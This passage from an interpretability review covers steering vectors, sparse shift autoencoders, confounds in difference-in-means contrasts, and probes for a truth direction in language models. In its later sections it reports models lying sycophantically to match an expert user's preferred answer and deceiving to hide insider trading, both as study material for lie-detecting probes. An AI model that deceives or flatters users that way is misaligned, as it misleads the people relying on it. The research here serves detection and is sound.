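These terms encourage a separation but do not guarantee that it is the right one. For example, if a variable s is distributed symmetrically around zero, s and s² are uncorrelated. A network could therefore put s in the shared code and s² in the private code without any penalty for overlap, even though s² contains only information already in s. The similarity loss has a different weakness, because it compares the domains as a whole. If flattery is equally common in medical and legal answers, the loss neither encourages nor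 discourages putting it in the shared code.

Each private encoder also needs a large training set from its own domain, as *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) points out. That paper reports better results with a single private encoder for all domains. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) tested an adapted Domain Separation Network on skin images and expert annotations, and found that it learned to predict the diagnosis but its reconstructions were no better than the reference. Success on the labelled task is therefore weak evidence that the shared and private codes have divided up the rest of the input sensibly.

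### Sparse Shift Autoencoders

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, bring the theory of pairs to language models. They begin with the linear representation hypothesis in the form

z = Ac

Here z is the activation and c lists the values of all the concepts in the text. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one concept. With superposition, c has more entries than z, so z alone does not determine c.

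A pair of texts makes the problem smaller. One of Joshi and colleagues' examples compares a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. Each description involves five concepts, but only three of them differ. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the texts have in common:

δᶻ = z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c) = A_V δᶜ_V

V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, and A_V contains only the columns of A for those concepts. The method only has to recover the concepts in V.

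A Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE) has an encoder r, which turns each difference into a code, and a decoder q, which turns the code back into a difference. Both are linear maps plus a constant. Training minimises the reconstruction error

E‖δᶻ − q(r(δᶻ))‖²

subject to the constraint that the code has at most β non-zero entries on average. The network must therefore explain each difference with few concept changes. A standard sparse autoencoder also looks for short explanations, but it has to explain the whole activation, including everything that the two texts share.

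The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. Activations are linear in the concepts, so z = Ac.
2. The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, which means there can be no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
3. The changes are varied enough to span all of the varying concepts, so that none of them is always a fixed combination of others.
4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change every other varying concept. When several concepts change together, the amounts must also vary continuously, without following a fixed linear relation.

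The first three assumptions are enough for linear identifiability, meaning that even without the sparsity constraint, any solution with the lowest possible error recovers the concept changes up to an invertible matrix L. This is not enough for steering, because each decoder column is then a weighted sum of concept directions, and adding it to an activation may change every concept in V. Finding L would require labelled pairs that differ in one concept at a time, which the method is meant to avoid.

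Adding the fourth assumption and the sparsity constraint gives identifiability up to permutation and scaling. Each decoder column is then the direction of exactly one concept, although the researcher still has to find out which. The proof sets the sparsity limit β to the true average number of changes per pair. The true code meets this limit and reconstructs the data perfectly, so every optimal solution must also have zero error. By the previous result, every such solution is a linear mixture of the true code. Joshi and colleagues then use an argument from earlier work to show that any mixture that does more than reorder and rescale the true code has more non-zero entries on average, and so breaks the limit.

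An example with three concepts shows why the pairs have to be diverse. Suppose a third of the pairs change concepts 1 and 2, a third change 2 and 3, and a third change 1 and 3. We can compare the true code with a mixed code whose first entry combines concepts 1 and 2 and whose other entries are correct.

| Concepts that change | Non-zero entries in the true code | Non-zero entries in the mixed code |
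|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 2.33 |

The pairs that change concepts 2 and 3 reveal the mixture. Concept 1 stays the same in these pairs, but the first entry of the mixed code still becomes active because it also contains concept 2. Setting β to 2 rules out the mixed code.

Suppose half of the pairs change concepts 1 and 2, and the other half change only concept 3. The true code has two non-zero entries for the first kind of pair and one for the second, an average of 1.5. The mixed code has the same counts, so the constraint doesn't penalise it. For example, if flattery and exclamation marks always changed together, the autoencoder could return any mixture of the two.

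The condition on amounts also matters. If concepts 1 and 2 in the first set of pairs changed by equal amounts whenever they changed together, an entry recording the difference between them would be zero on the pairs where both change. The mixed code would then average 2 and satisfy the constraint. Concepts that are either on or off can cause this problem because they always change by a fixed amount. Joshi and colleagues note that a weaker, more technical condition would also be enough for their theorem.

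These assumptions are easier to meet than they may look. All but one of the varying concepts can change in every pair, and the concepts can be correlated with one another. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers could even pair randomly chosen sentences. But more varied sentences add concepts to V, and random pairs from a large corpus might well vary in more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which would violate the second assumption.

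### How well Sparse Shift Autoencoders work

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They compared it with GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma models, and with linear probes with access to the labels. Four of the data sets consist of roughly 100 to 200 word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". The others use longer texts from existing benchmarks. The scores are MCCs.

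| Data set | SSAE | GemmaScope | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (English to French) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Language and gender | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

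The largest gain is on correlated concepts, where the word pairs change from English to either French or German, the kind of case where the theory predicts that pairs should help. The results are much weaker on the behaviours that a safety researcher would care about most. For a single labelled concept, the MCC is the correlation between the label and the best-matching latent. A correlation of 0.71 accounts for only half of the variance in the label, and 0.62 for less than 40%. The probes' high scores suggest that the information was there in linear form and that the autoencoder failed to isolate it.

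The advantage also depends on the model. On Pythia, which has only 70 million parameters, the SSAE scored 0.71 on correlated concepts and an existing sparse autoencoder scored 0.70. On sycophancy the SSAE did worse, scoring 0.43 against 0.49.

Another difficulty is the size of the code. The theory assumes one entry for each varying concept, but nobody knows how many concepts vary in ordinary text, so the main experiments used codes as large as the activation itself. In a separate test on correlated concepts, a code of the right size had an MCC of 0.99 and a larger one had 0.75. Joshi and colleagues do not explain why the larger code did so much worse than in the main experiment, where the MCC was 0.90. Larger codes produced more accurate steering vectors despite their lower MCC, so MCC isn't a reliable guide to how well a direction will steer.

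Training also departs from the theorem in how it enforces sparsity. The number of non-zero entries is hard to optimise, so training limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead. The guarantee therefore does not strictly cover the networks that Joshi and colleagues trained.

The steering test compared each learned vector with the actual difference between two activations that differed in a single concept. SSAE vectors were generally closer in direction to that difference than vectors from the other methods, most clearly on the two data sets with two varying concepts. An SSAE vector for changing English to French, learned from words for professions, also worked on words for household objects, while vectors from standard sparse autoencoders transferred no better than simple baselines.

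The team then used a gender vector to steer Gemma's writing about people in stereotypically male jobs. The model switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than it did with GemmaScope. Steering could also change more than gender. At the highest strength, one continuation about a physicist working late switched into Japanese and said she was a physicist.

Joshi and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and do not claim that their method is better than sparse autoencoders in general. They say the method needs testing on more complex data and harder tasks before anyone can judge its value for alignment. They chose the last layer partly because the linear representation hypothesis has better theoretical support there. When they tried other layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering vectors were most accurate at the last layer and nearly as accurate around the middle.

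### Contrasts between behaviours

An SSAE finds whatever varies between texts, whether or not it affects the model's behaviour. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues look only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. The researcher sorts inputs into classes by how the model responds, for example by how likely it is to refuse, but doesn't have to label the concepts or supply matched pairs.

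A causal differentiating concept between two classes is one whose value has to change for the model's behaviour to move from one class to the other. Changing that concept alone must be enough to cause the move for at least some inputs, and changing any other single concept must never be enough. The main assumption is that every concept plays this role for some pair of classes. A second is that the log-odds between classes are linear in the concepts.

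The running example is a model that reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants and others with middling incomes, it answers yes more often if the person is a man. The four classes are therefore high earners, low earners, middle-income men and middle-income women. Each concept has a pair of classes that isolates it, since occupation separates the high earners from the low earners and gender separates the two middle-income classes.

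The method compresses the model's final-layer activation into a short code and trains the code to predict the class. This alone would recover the concepts only up to a linear mixture. To remove the mixture, for each two classes the method guesses one coordinate that should change between them, then searches for its own matched pairs, which are examples from the two classes whose codes differ only in that coordinate. Under the two assumptions, the solution identifies the concepts up to permutation and scaling.

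Goyal and colleagues tested this with real biographies and simulated answers, so that they knew the true concepts. On activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their method had an MCC of 0.81. A code trained to reconstruct its input and predict the class, but without the search for matched pairs, scored 0.54, and the two most useful latents from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.51. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sparse autoencoder, which was not trained to predict the classes. But even when the team used the true labels to pick its best latent for each concept, the autoencoder scored 0.76 on a separate measure of disentanglement, while their method scored 0.86. The simulation was designed to satisfy the sparsity assumption, so the results show that the method works when the assumption is true, but not how often it is true.

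They also applied the method to refusal in the same Llama model, using harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only sound harmful. The three groups separated along the axes of a two-dimensional code. Goyal and colleagues interpret these axes as harmfulness and topic, but there are no true factors to compare them with, and they acknowledge that the assumption cannot be verified in this setting.

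The assumption could fail if the flattering model flatters users only when they both propose an answer and sound unsure of it. Adding doubt would then trigger flattery for a user who has confidently proposed an answer, and adding a proposal would trigger it for a user who is unsure but has proposed nothing. Neither concept is the only one that can change the behaviour, so neither qualifies. Dividing answers into flattering and plain also gives only one pair of classes, which can isolate at most one concept. A researcher would need finer classes, such as different amounts of praise, to find more.

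Joshi and colleagues point out that this method cannot extract steering vectors, and Goyal and colleagues leave its use for steering to future work.

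## What does the difference between two sets of prompts contain?

Researchers who want a steering vector usually use a simpler contrast, the difference in means:

v = (1/n₊) Σ h⁺ᵢ − (1/n₋) Σ h⁻ⱼ

Here h⁺ᵢ is the activation on the i-th of n₊ positive examples, which show the behaviour, and h⁻ⱼ is the activation on the j-th of n₋ negative examples, which don't. Computing the vector requires no training. The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences the researcher didn't intend.

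The formula doesn't specify which tokens the activations come from, and practice varies. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts per behaviour, written from a shared template, and takes the activation at the last token of each prompt. Hiramatsu and colleagues average activations over every token of the model's responses. Some people also use "difference of means" for methods that subtract the activations for a single pair of prompts, without averaging.

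### How a confound enters

Suppose flattery has unit direction u and medicine has unit direction w. Each answer then has the activation

h = bu + cw + r,

where b is 1 if the answer flatters the user, c is 1 if it is about medicine, and both are otherwise 0. The remainder r is everything else, and we can assume that its average r̄ is the same in both sets. If 90% of the flattering answers are about medicine but only 30% of the plain ones are, the averages are:

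- Flattering answers: u + 0.9w + r̄
- Plain answers: 0.3w + r̄

The difference is v = u + 0.6w. Collecting more answers in the same proportions makes the estimate of v more precise but doesn't remove the unwanted 0.6w term.

If u and w are perpendicular and we ignore r, a plain medical answer scores 0.6 along v and a plain cooking answer scores 0. A flattery detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the medical answer. Steering with v would make answers both more flattering and more medical.

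The same thing happens with images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an age direction that also changes gender because it was computed mostly from old men.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created such a confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted its instructions into five topic groups. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. Each concept's steering vector was its average activation minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed data, this vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. The steering score,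 which combines concept strength, fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed data.

### Balancing the contrast

The simplest way to avoid a known confound is to collect all four combinations of behaviour and context in equal numbers. Leaving out r, their activations are:

| | Medicine | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | u + w | u |
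| Plain | w | 0 |

The flattering answers now average u + 0.5w and the plain ones 0.5w, so the difference is u. This holds for any angle between u and w. If the data are already skewed, the researcher can compute the difference within each topic and then average the results, as long as every topic has both kinds of answer.

Using 90% medical answers on both sides would also remove w, but the vector would then mostly describe how the model flatters people who ask about medicine. This matters if flattery works differently across topics. In the earlier example, flattery shifted activations by 4 in medicine and by 0 in cooking, so the 90% medical data would give 3.6, while an even split would give 2.

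A balanced design controls only for confounds that the researcher has thought of. Matched pairs, in which the model answers the same question with and without flattery, balance everything that depends on the question. They don't control for differences between the answers, such as the flattering ones being longer or having more exclamation marks.

Some combinations may also not exist. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked models whether a statement follows from a premise or contradicts it. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered "entailment" every time. It was almost always right on entailments such as "if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice", but it got none of 4,957 contradictions right, so there were no successes with that label. Success therefore depended almost entirely on which label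 was correct, and the difference between successes and failures mostly captured the label.

The resulting vector pushed the model towards answering "contradiction". When Yuan and Vlachos applied it only to contradiction questions, accuracy therefore rose to 100%, which could be mistaken for better reasoning. On questions that the model already answered correctly, the vector cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. Using the main direction of variation instead of the difference in means helped little, and accuracy still fell to 44.2%, because the confound was in the data. They suggest balancing successes and failures by label, but this model had no correct "contradiction" answers to balance with.

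The choice of prompts affects the vector even when there is no obvious confound. Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well on average, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy to steer with the others. This could be because each vector contains the behaviour plus something from its own prompts, or because several different directions can produce the same behaviour.

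### Projecting the context out

If rebalancing the data is impractical, the usual repair is to estimate the context direction and project it out of the vector:

v′ = v − (v·w)w

The result is perpendicular to w. If u and w are already perpendicular, v·w is 0.6 and v′ is u. This repair can work well. When Xenos and colleagues projected out the topic direction using the true topic labels, the steering score recovered from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above its level with balanced data.

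The calculation changes if u and w are not perpendicular. Suppose their cosine is 0.5. Now v·w is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so

v′ = u + 0.6w − 1.1w = u − 0.5w

Projecting out w removes the confound and then subtracts another 0.5w. The result is u − 0.5w regardless of the amount of confounding, even if there was none and the researcher started with the correct vector u.

A check along w would not reveal the mistake. The table shows what happens to a plain medical answer when we add each vector.

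| Vector added | Flattery (b) | Medicine (c) | Reading along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| u − 0.5w | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding the projected vector lowers the medicine factor c by 0.5, while adding the correct vector leaves it unchanged. The reading along w is misleading because of cross-talk. It equals c + 0.5b, so it stays the same when we add the projected vector and rises when we add the correct vector. To read medicine alone, we can use the vector (w − 0.5u)/0.75, which gives 1 on w and 0 on u. The reading along this vector falls from 1 to 0.5 when we add the projected vector.

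So orthogonal directions differ from independent factors. Directions are orthogonal if they are at right angles in activation space, while factors are independent, in the sense that matters for control, if either can change while the other stays the same. Flattery and medicine are independent in this sense because all four combinations of their presence and absence are possible, even though their directions overlap. Making the steering vector orthogonal to w couples them.

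Whether the drop in the medicine factor affects the answer depends on how later layers measure medicine. If they measure it along w itself, the projected vector will not change their measurement, but the correct vector will. If they use the corrected readout, the projected vector will make the answer less medical. The angles alone don't show which readout the layers use, so the researcher has to look at what the model writes. Concept erasure, which makes a property impossible to predict linearly, can involve many such projections.

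Overlap between features is hard to avoid in superposition. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) bounds the mismatch between the intended and actual effects of changing one feature, and shows in a small simulation that the mismatch shrinks as feature directions overlap less. A model trained to have nearly orthogonal features would therefore be easier to edit, but most researchers work with models that someone else trained. Xenos and colleagues cite recent findings that behaviours occupy overlapping subspaces and that orthogonalising them doesn't guarantee independence.

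Their own method uses activations from several concepts instead of topic labels. It finds the directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along them. On the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction and scored 0.543. The method relies on the confound also varying among the other concepts. If only the target concept had medical examples, the method would treat medicine as part of the target.

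Removing a confound can also remove something useful. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) steered models to reduce social bias on questions where one option is "unknown". In one test, the ordinary contrastive direction made models choose "unknown" 7.1 percentage points more often, which can make a model look less biased without changing its preferences. A direction constrained not to affect this rate changed it by only 0.5 points and reduced biased preferences more. But on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the confound was smaller, the ordinary direction reduced the measure of biased preference by 0.050, while the constrained direction increased it by 0.012.

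### Splitting a composite vector into parts

Balancing and projection require the researcher to name the confounds in advance. Hiramatsu and colleagues instead try to discover what a difference-in-means vector contains. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, has four steps:

1. **Pair the activations.** For each token in the positive set, the method finds the negative token with the most similar activation in the same batch, and subtracts the second activation from the first. An activation reflects both the word and its context, so matching similar activations should cancel much of what they share and leave the difference in context.
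2. **Train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences.** It has only 16 latents, about four of them active for each difference. Latents can't be negative and the decoder has no constant term, so the autoencoder rebuilds every difference by adding up some of 16 directions.
3. **Interpret each direction by steering.** The model answers ten general instructions with and without the direction added, and a second language model describes what changed.
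4. **Filter the directions.** Language-model judges discard directions that are irrelevant to the positive data, or whose effect on new instructions doesn't match their description. They then vote on which of the remaining directions represent distinct concepts.

Unlike Sparse Shift Autoencoders, which also learn from differences, this method is not guaranteed to recover the true factors. Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that their decomposition is unique.

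The medical test used answers to biomedical research questions as the positive set and answers to general instructions as the negative set. At a layer three-quarters of the way through a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, four directions remained. The judges described them as cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatments and procedures, research studies and findings, and diseases and their complications. Someone who wanted a vector for "medicine" might not expect a separate direction for research, which probably appears because the questions in the positive set are about biomedical research.

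To measure consistency, the team steered the model on 128 further instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering added to each answer. They converted these names into text embeddings, vectors that represent meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity between every pair. A direction that always adds the same concept would score 1. In the Qwen example, the composite vector scored 0.205 and its four parts averaged 0.329. The composite added concepts as different as mouse models, immune signalling and fuel consumption in heavy traffic.

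The next table includes a control because the filter itself selects for consistency. For the control, the team picked 16 individual differences at random instead of using the autoencoder, then interpreted and filtered them in the same way. Numbers in brackets show how many directions passed the filter.

| Medical data | Composite | Autoencoder parts | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layer | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
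| Qwen, later layer | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama, middle layer | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama, later layer | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) |

The team ran the same comparison on data that contrasts unsafe answers with safe ones, which makes eight settings in all. In seven of them, at least one random difference passed the filter, and in five of those seven, the random differences that passed were more consistent than the composite. Filtering therefore explains part of the improvement. The autoencoder still did better than random selection in six of the seven, and it produced 36 usable directions in total, compared with 13 for random selection.

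The exception was the middle layer of Qwen on the safety data, where the composite scored 0.504 and its seven parts averaged 0.438. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that this composite was mostly about cyberattacks, so it consistently added the same concept. The parts covered a wider range of subjects, and some were less consistent than the composite. The score measures how narrow a direction's effect is, and that effect can be narrow because one unwanted feature dominates the direction. With a different random seed, the parts scored higher than the composite, at 0.574 against 0.505.

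The composites seem to be sums of directions that the autoencoders learned. When the team passed the composite vectors through the trained autoencoders, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. But each composite used between 9 and 14 of the 16 latents, and at most 7 directions passed the filter in any setting. Much of a composite may therefore have no accepted description.

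The number of parts also depends on the size of the autoencoder. On the safety data, enlarging the autoencoder from 16 latents to 128 raised the number of surviving directions from 7 to 33, with finer distinctions between them. Singular value decomposition, a standard method that produces perpendicular directions, gave parts with similar consistency scores at 16 dimensions but often different meanings. Two methods can therefore split one vector into different lists of plausible concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues claim behavioural rather than geometric independence, meaning that the parts have distinguishable effects without being at right angles. They had no human labels to check the language models' judgements against.

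In a separate safety experiment, the team also found evidence that a composite vector can contain parts with opposing effects.

### When the label itself is a bundle

A behaviour's name may cover several factors, although so far we have treated flattery as a single factor and everything else in the vector as contamination. Suppose 80% of the answers in a "sycophantic" set contain praise and 60% agree with false claims, while in the comparison set each figure is 10%. If praise has direction p and false agreement has direction a, the difference between the sets is 0.7p + 0.5a, which has the same form as u + 0.6w. The arithmetic doesn't distinguish a confound from a component of the behaviour, so the researcher has to decide which factors count as part of the behaviour.

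Vennemeyer and colleagues separated these parts with a design similar to the four-way table above. Across nine data sets, they independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the response included praise, so praise was no more common with false claims than with true ones. For example, a user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5, and the response might agree or disagree, with or without calling the user brilliant.

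They also tried to rule out less obvious confounds. If the model didn't know the answer, agreeing with a false claim could be a mistake instead of sycophancy, so they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts, with the right answer clearly more probable than any alternative. They varied the wording of the praise and added neutral remarks, such as "perfectly adequate", so that the vector would not just detect adjectives. Some prompts introduced the user as a mathematics professor, which made praise for simple subtraction clearly excessive.

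The directions then separated at different depths. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, praise was distinguishable by layer 8, but the two kinds of agreement were not clearly separable until around layer 20. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same progression. In the early layers, a classifier labelled 5,763 of 10,000 false agreements correctly and nearly all the others as true agreements. In the late layers, the classifier labelled 9,251 correctly.

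To test whether each behaviour could change alone, the team steered towards false agreement and praise, and away from true agreement, which was already at its maximum. They counted a layer as selective if the target behaviour changed by at least 3 percentage points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. For this comparison, they treated changes of less than 1 point in the other behaviours as 1 point. The first two columns of numbers are averages across layers.

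| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target (points) | Largest other change (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 30B | False agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| Qwen 30B | True agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| Qwen 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen 4B | False agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Qwen 4B | True agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Qwen 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
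| Llama 8B | False agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Llama 8B | True agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| Llama 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

In every model, steering could change each behaviour with little effect on the other two, but usually in fewer than half of the layers. Steering also remained selective after the team projected out the directions of the other two behaviours. This projection is safer in layers where the directions are nearly perpendicular. In Qwen's early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are almost parallel, so projecting one out of the other would leave a vector with only about 14% of its original length.

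The separation was weaker in more realistic tests. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, the large Qwen model agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time. Steering against false agreement reduced this by 4.5 points and true agreement by 0.2, so the effect was selective but small. In longer conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief, steering towards false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns sooner, compared with 0.02 for the true-agreement vector. It also added 0.14 changes of position per conversation, but the true-agreement vector added 0.10, so the effects of the two vectors were much less distinct on that measure.

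The evidence on praise has different weaknesses. The team measured praise by having the model complete a sentence beginning "you are" and classifying the adjective it chose. Completing that sentence is quite different from flattering someone unprompted in an ordinary answer, and the more realistic benchmarks didn't test for praise. The team also counted all praise in its data as sycophantic, so the experiment can't show whether deserved praise has its own direction.

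Vennemeyer and colleagues use a theorem by the researcher Nora Belrose to reconcile these results with earlier work that successfully steered "sycophancy" with one vector. The theorem implies that a difference-in-means vector still overlaps with the underlying concepts when the labels mix them together. In the example above, adding 0.7p + 0.5a would increase both praise and false agreement, so an overall sycophancy score would rise. That score could fail to show a loss of true agreement if the comparison set happened to contain a different amount of it.

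People's judgements of sycophancy also have several components. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) used human ratings of chatbots and found three related factors, which it calls uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters disliked obsequiousness but saw excitement positively, so a vector that reduced all three might remove something users enjoy. The three factors share an overall construct in the ratings, but a model may not represent them along one direction, because behaviours that often occur together can still change separately.

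Praise may also combine several behaviours. *Sycophantic Praise* distinguishes praise for the person, for their process and for the outcome. Vennemeyer and colleagues mostly give examples that praise the user or the question, so it is unclear whether their vector would also stop a model from exaggerating the quality of someone's work.

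## Is a behaviour represented the same way in every context?

A vector built from flattering medical answers will work on legal answers only if the model represents flattery in much the same way in both. Much of the research on this question concerns truthfulness. Researchers disagree about whether models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones in every context. Such a direction would make a simple lie detector.

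### The dispute over a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a general truth direction using sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They recorded the activations of Llama 2 models and plotted them along the two directions with the most variation. True statements separated from false ones within each set, and the axis that separated one set often separated others. Probes trained on one set also worked on others, and editing the activations could make a model treat false statements as true.

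Such a probe might detect probable text instead of true text, so Marks and Tegmark included negated statements. After "The city of Paris is not in", the country the model assigns the highest probability to is France, which makes the statement false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between probability and truth was 0.85 for ordinary statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that works on both can't be relying on probability alone.

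The axes did not always align. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter model the direction was the same for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models also represent simpler features, which go with truth in some datasets and with falsehood in others. For example, Paris and France are closely associated whether or not a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on statements without "not" may therefore learn the association and label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained earlier failures on negation with a two-dimensional truth subspace instead of a one-dimensional one.

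A model may learn such a direction because it helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small one-layer network on text in which true statements appear next to other true statements, and false ones next to false ones, so whether the text so far is true helps predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly.

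Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue against a universal direction. They had three language models answer questions from seven data sets, and for each set they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly failed on other sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the activation's numbers, and most pairs overlapped by less than 15%. Orgad and colleagues had reported similar failures across question-answering data sets. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers to science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. In five models, no pair had a cosine similarity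 above 0.31, and most had an absolute value below 0.17.

The two sides measured slightly different things. Marks and Tegmark's probes detect whether a statement in the prompt is true, while those of Azizian and colleagues predict whether the model has just answered correctly. A model that gets an answer wrong may not internally represent that the answer is wrong, so probes for correctness may have to rely on signs that the question is hard, and word problems are hard for different reasons than trivia questions.

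### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that both sides are partly right because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between.

They built data sets for five kinds of truth: truth by definition (a triangle has three sides), empirical truth (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and ethical truth (judgements of right and wrong). The first four sets have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. A language model wrote these statements, and the team removed poor ones by hand. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark.

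Two other sets contain less straightforward lies. For sycophantic lying, the team asked a model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Each lie has a matching honest example in which the same expert suggests the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

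In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against what the user asked for, so it counts as the lie in this set. The team also used earlier tests in which models deceive to achieve a goal, for example by hiding insider trading.

The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen dishonest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but reached only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set reached about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones, as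 expected from its reversed labels.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe, and they conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on single domains can fail to find it.

### Does one probe that works everywhere imply one shared feature?

A joint probe can work in every domain even if a model has no truth feature that the domains share. Suppose the model represents truth along d₁ in medicine and along a perpendicular direction, d₂, in cooking. A true medical statement has the value 1 along d₁ and a false one has −1, while both have 0 along d₂. For cooking statements, the values along d₁ and d₂ are swapped. A probe with the direction d₁ + d₂ gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, so it classifies both domains perfectly. This works as long as statements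 from each domain have values near 0 along the other domain's direction.

Azizian and colleagues found that one probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as a probe made by adding the weights of seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the seven directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere. But adding the weights would also have worked if all seven probes had been identical.

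Other tests can distinguish the two cases. In the table, law is a new domain, and in the right-hand column it has its own perpendicular direction.

| Test | One shared direction | Separate perpendicular directions |
|---|---|---|
| Train on medicine and cooking, test on both | Works | Works |
| Train on medicine, test on cooking | Works | Chance |
| Train on medicine and cooking, test on law | Works | Chance |
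| Remove the medical direction, retrain on cooking | Chance | Works |
| Remove the joint probe's direction, retrain on each domain | Chance | Works |
| Steer along the medical direction, measure cooking answers | Truthfulness changes | No change |

A real model may have both a shared direction and separate ones. A probe could then transfer between domains and still work after the shared direction is removed. Transfer also doesn't prove that the shared feature is truth. If false statements are less fluent in both domains, a probe for fluency would transfer just as well.

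Azizian and colleagues tested how well probes transfer to a new domain. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that task, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate probes. Ying and colleagues cite a more hopeful 2024 result by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on more than 40 data sets generalised robustly to new tasks.

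There is good evidence of a shared representation across the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth, which would be impossible if the two used perpendicular directions. The evidence is much weaker for sycophantic lying, because single-domain probes barely transfer and the case for a general direction rests on the joint probe. Ying and colleagues define truth directions only by what they encode, so any direction that classifies every domain counts as general. They also say such directions may be sums of domain-specific ones.

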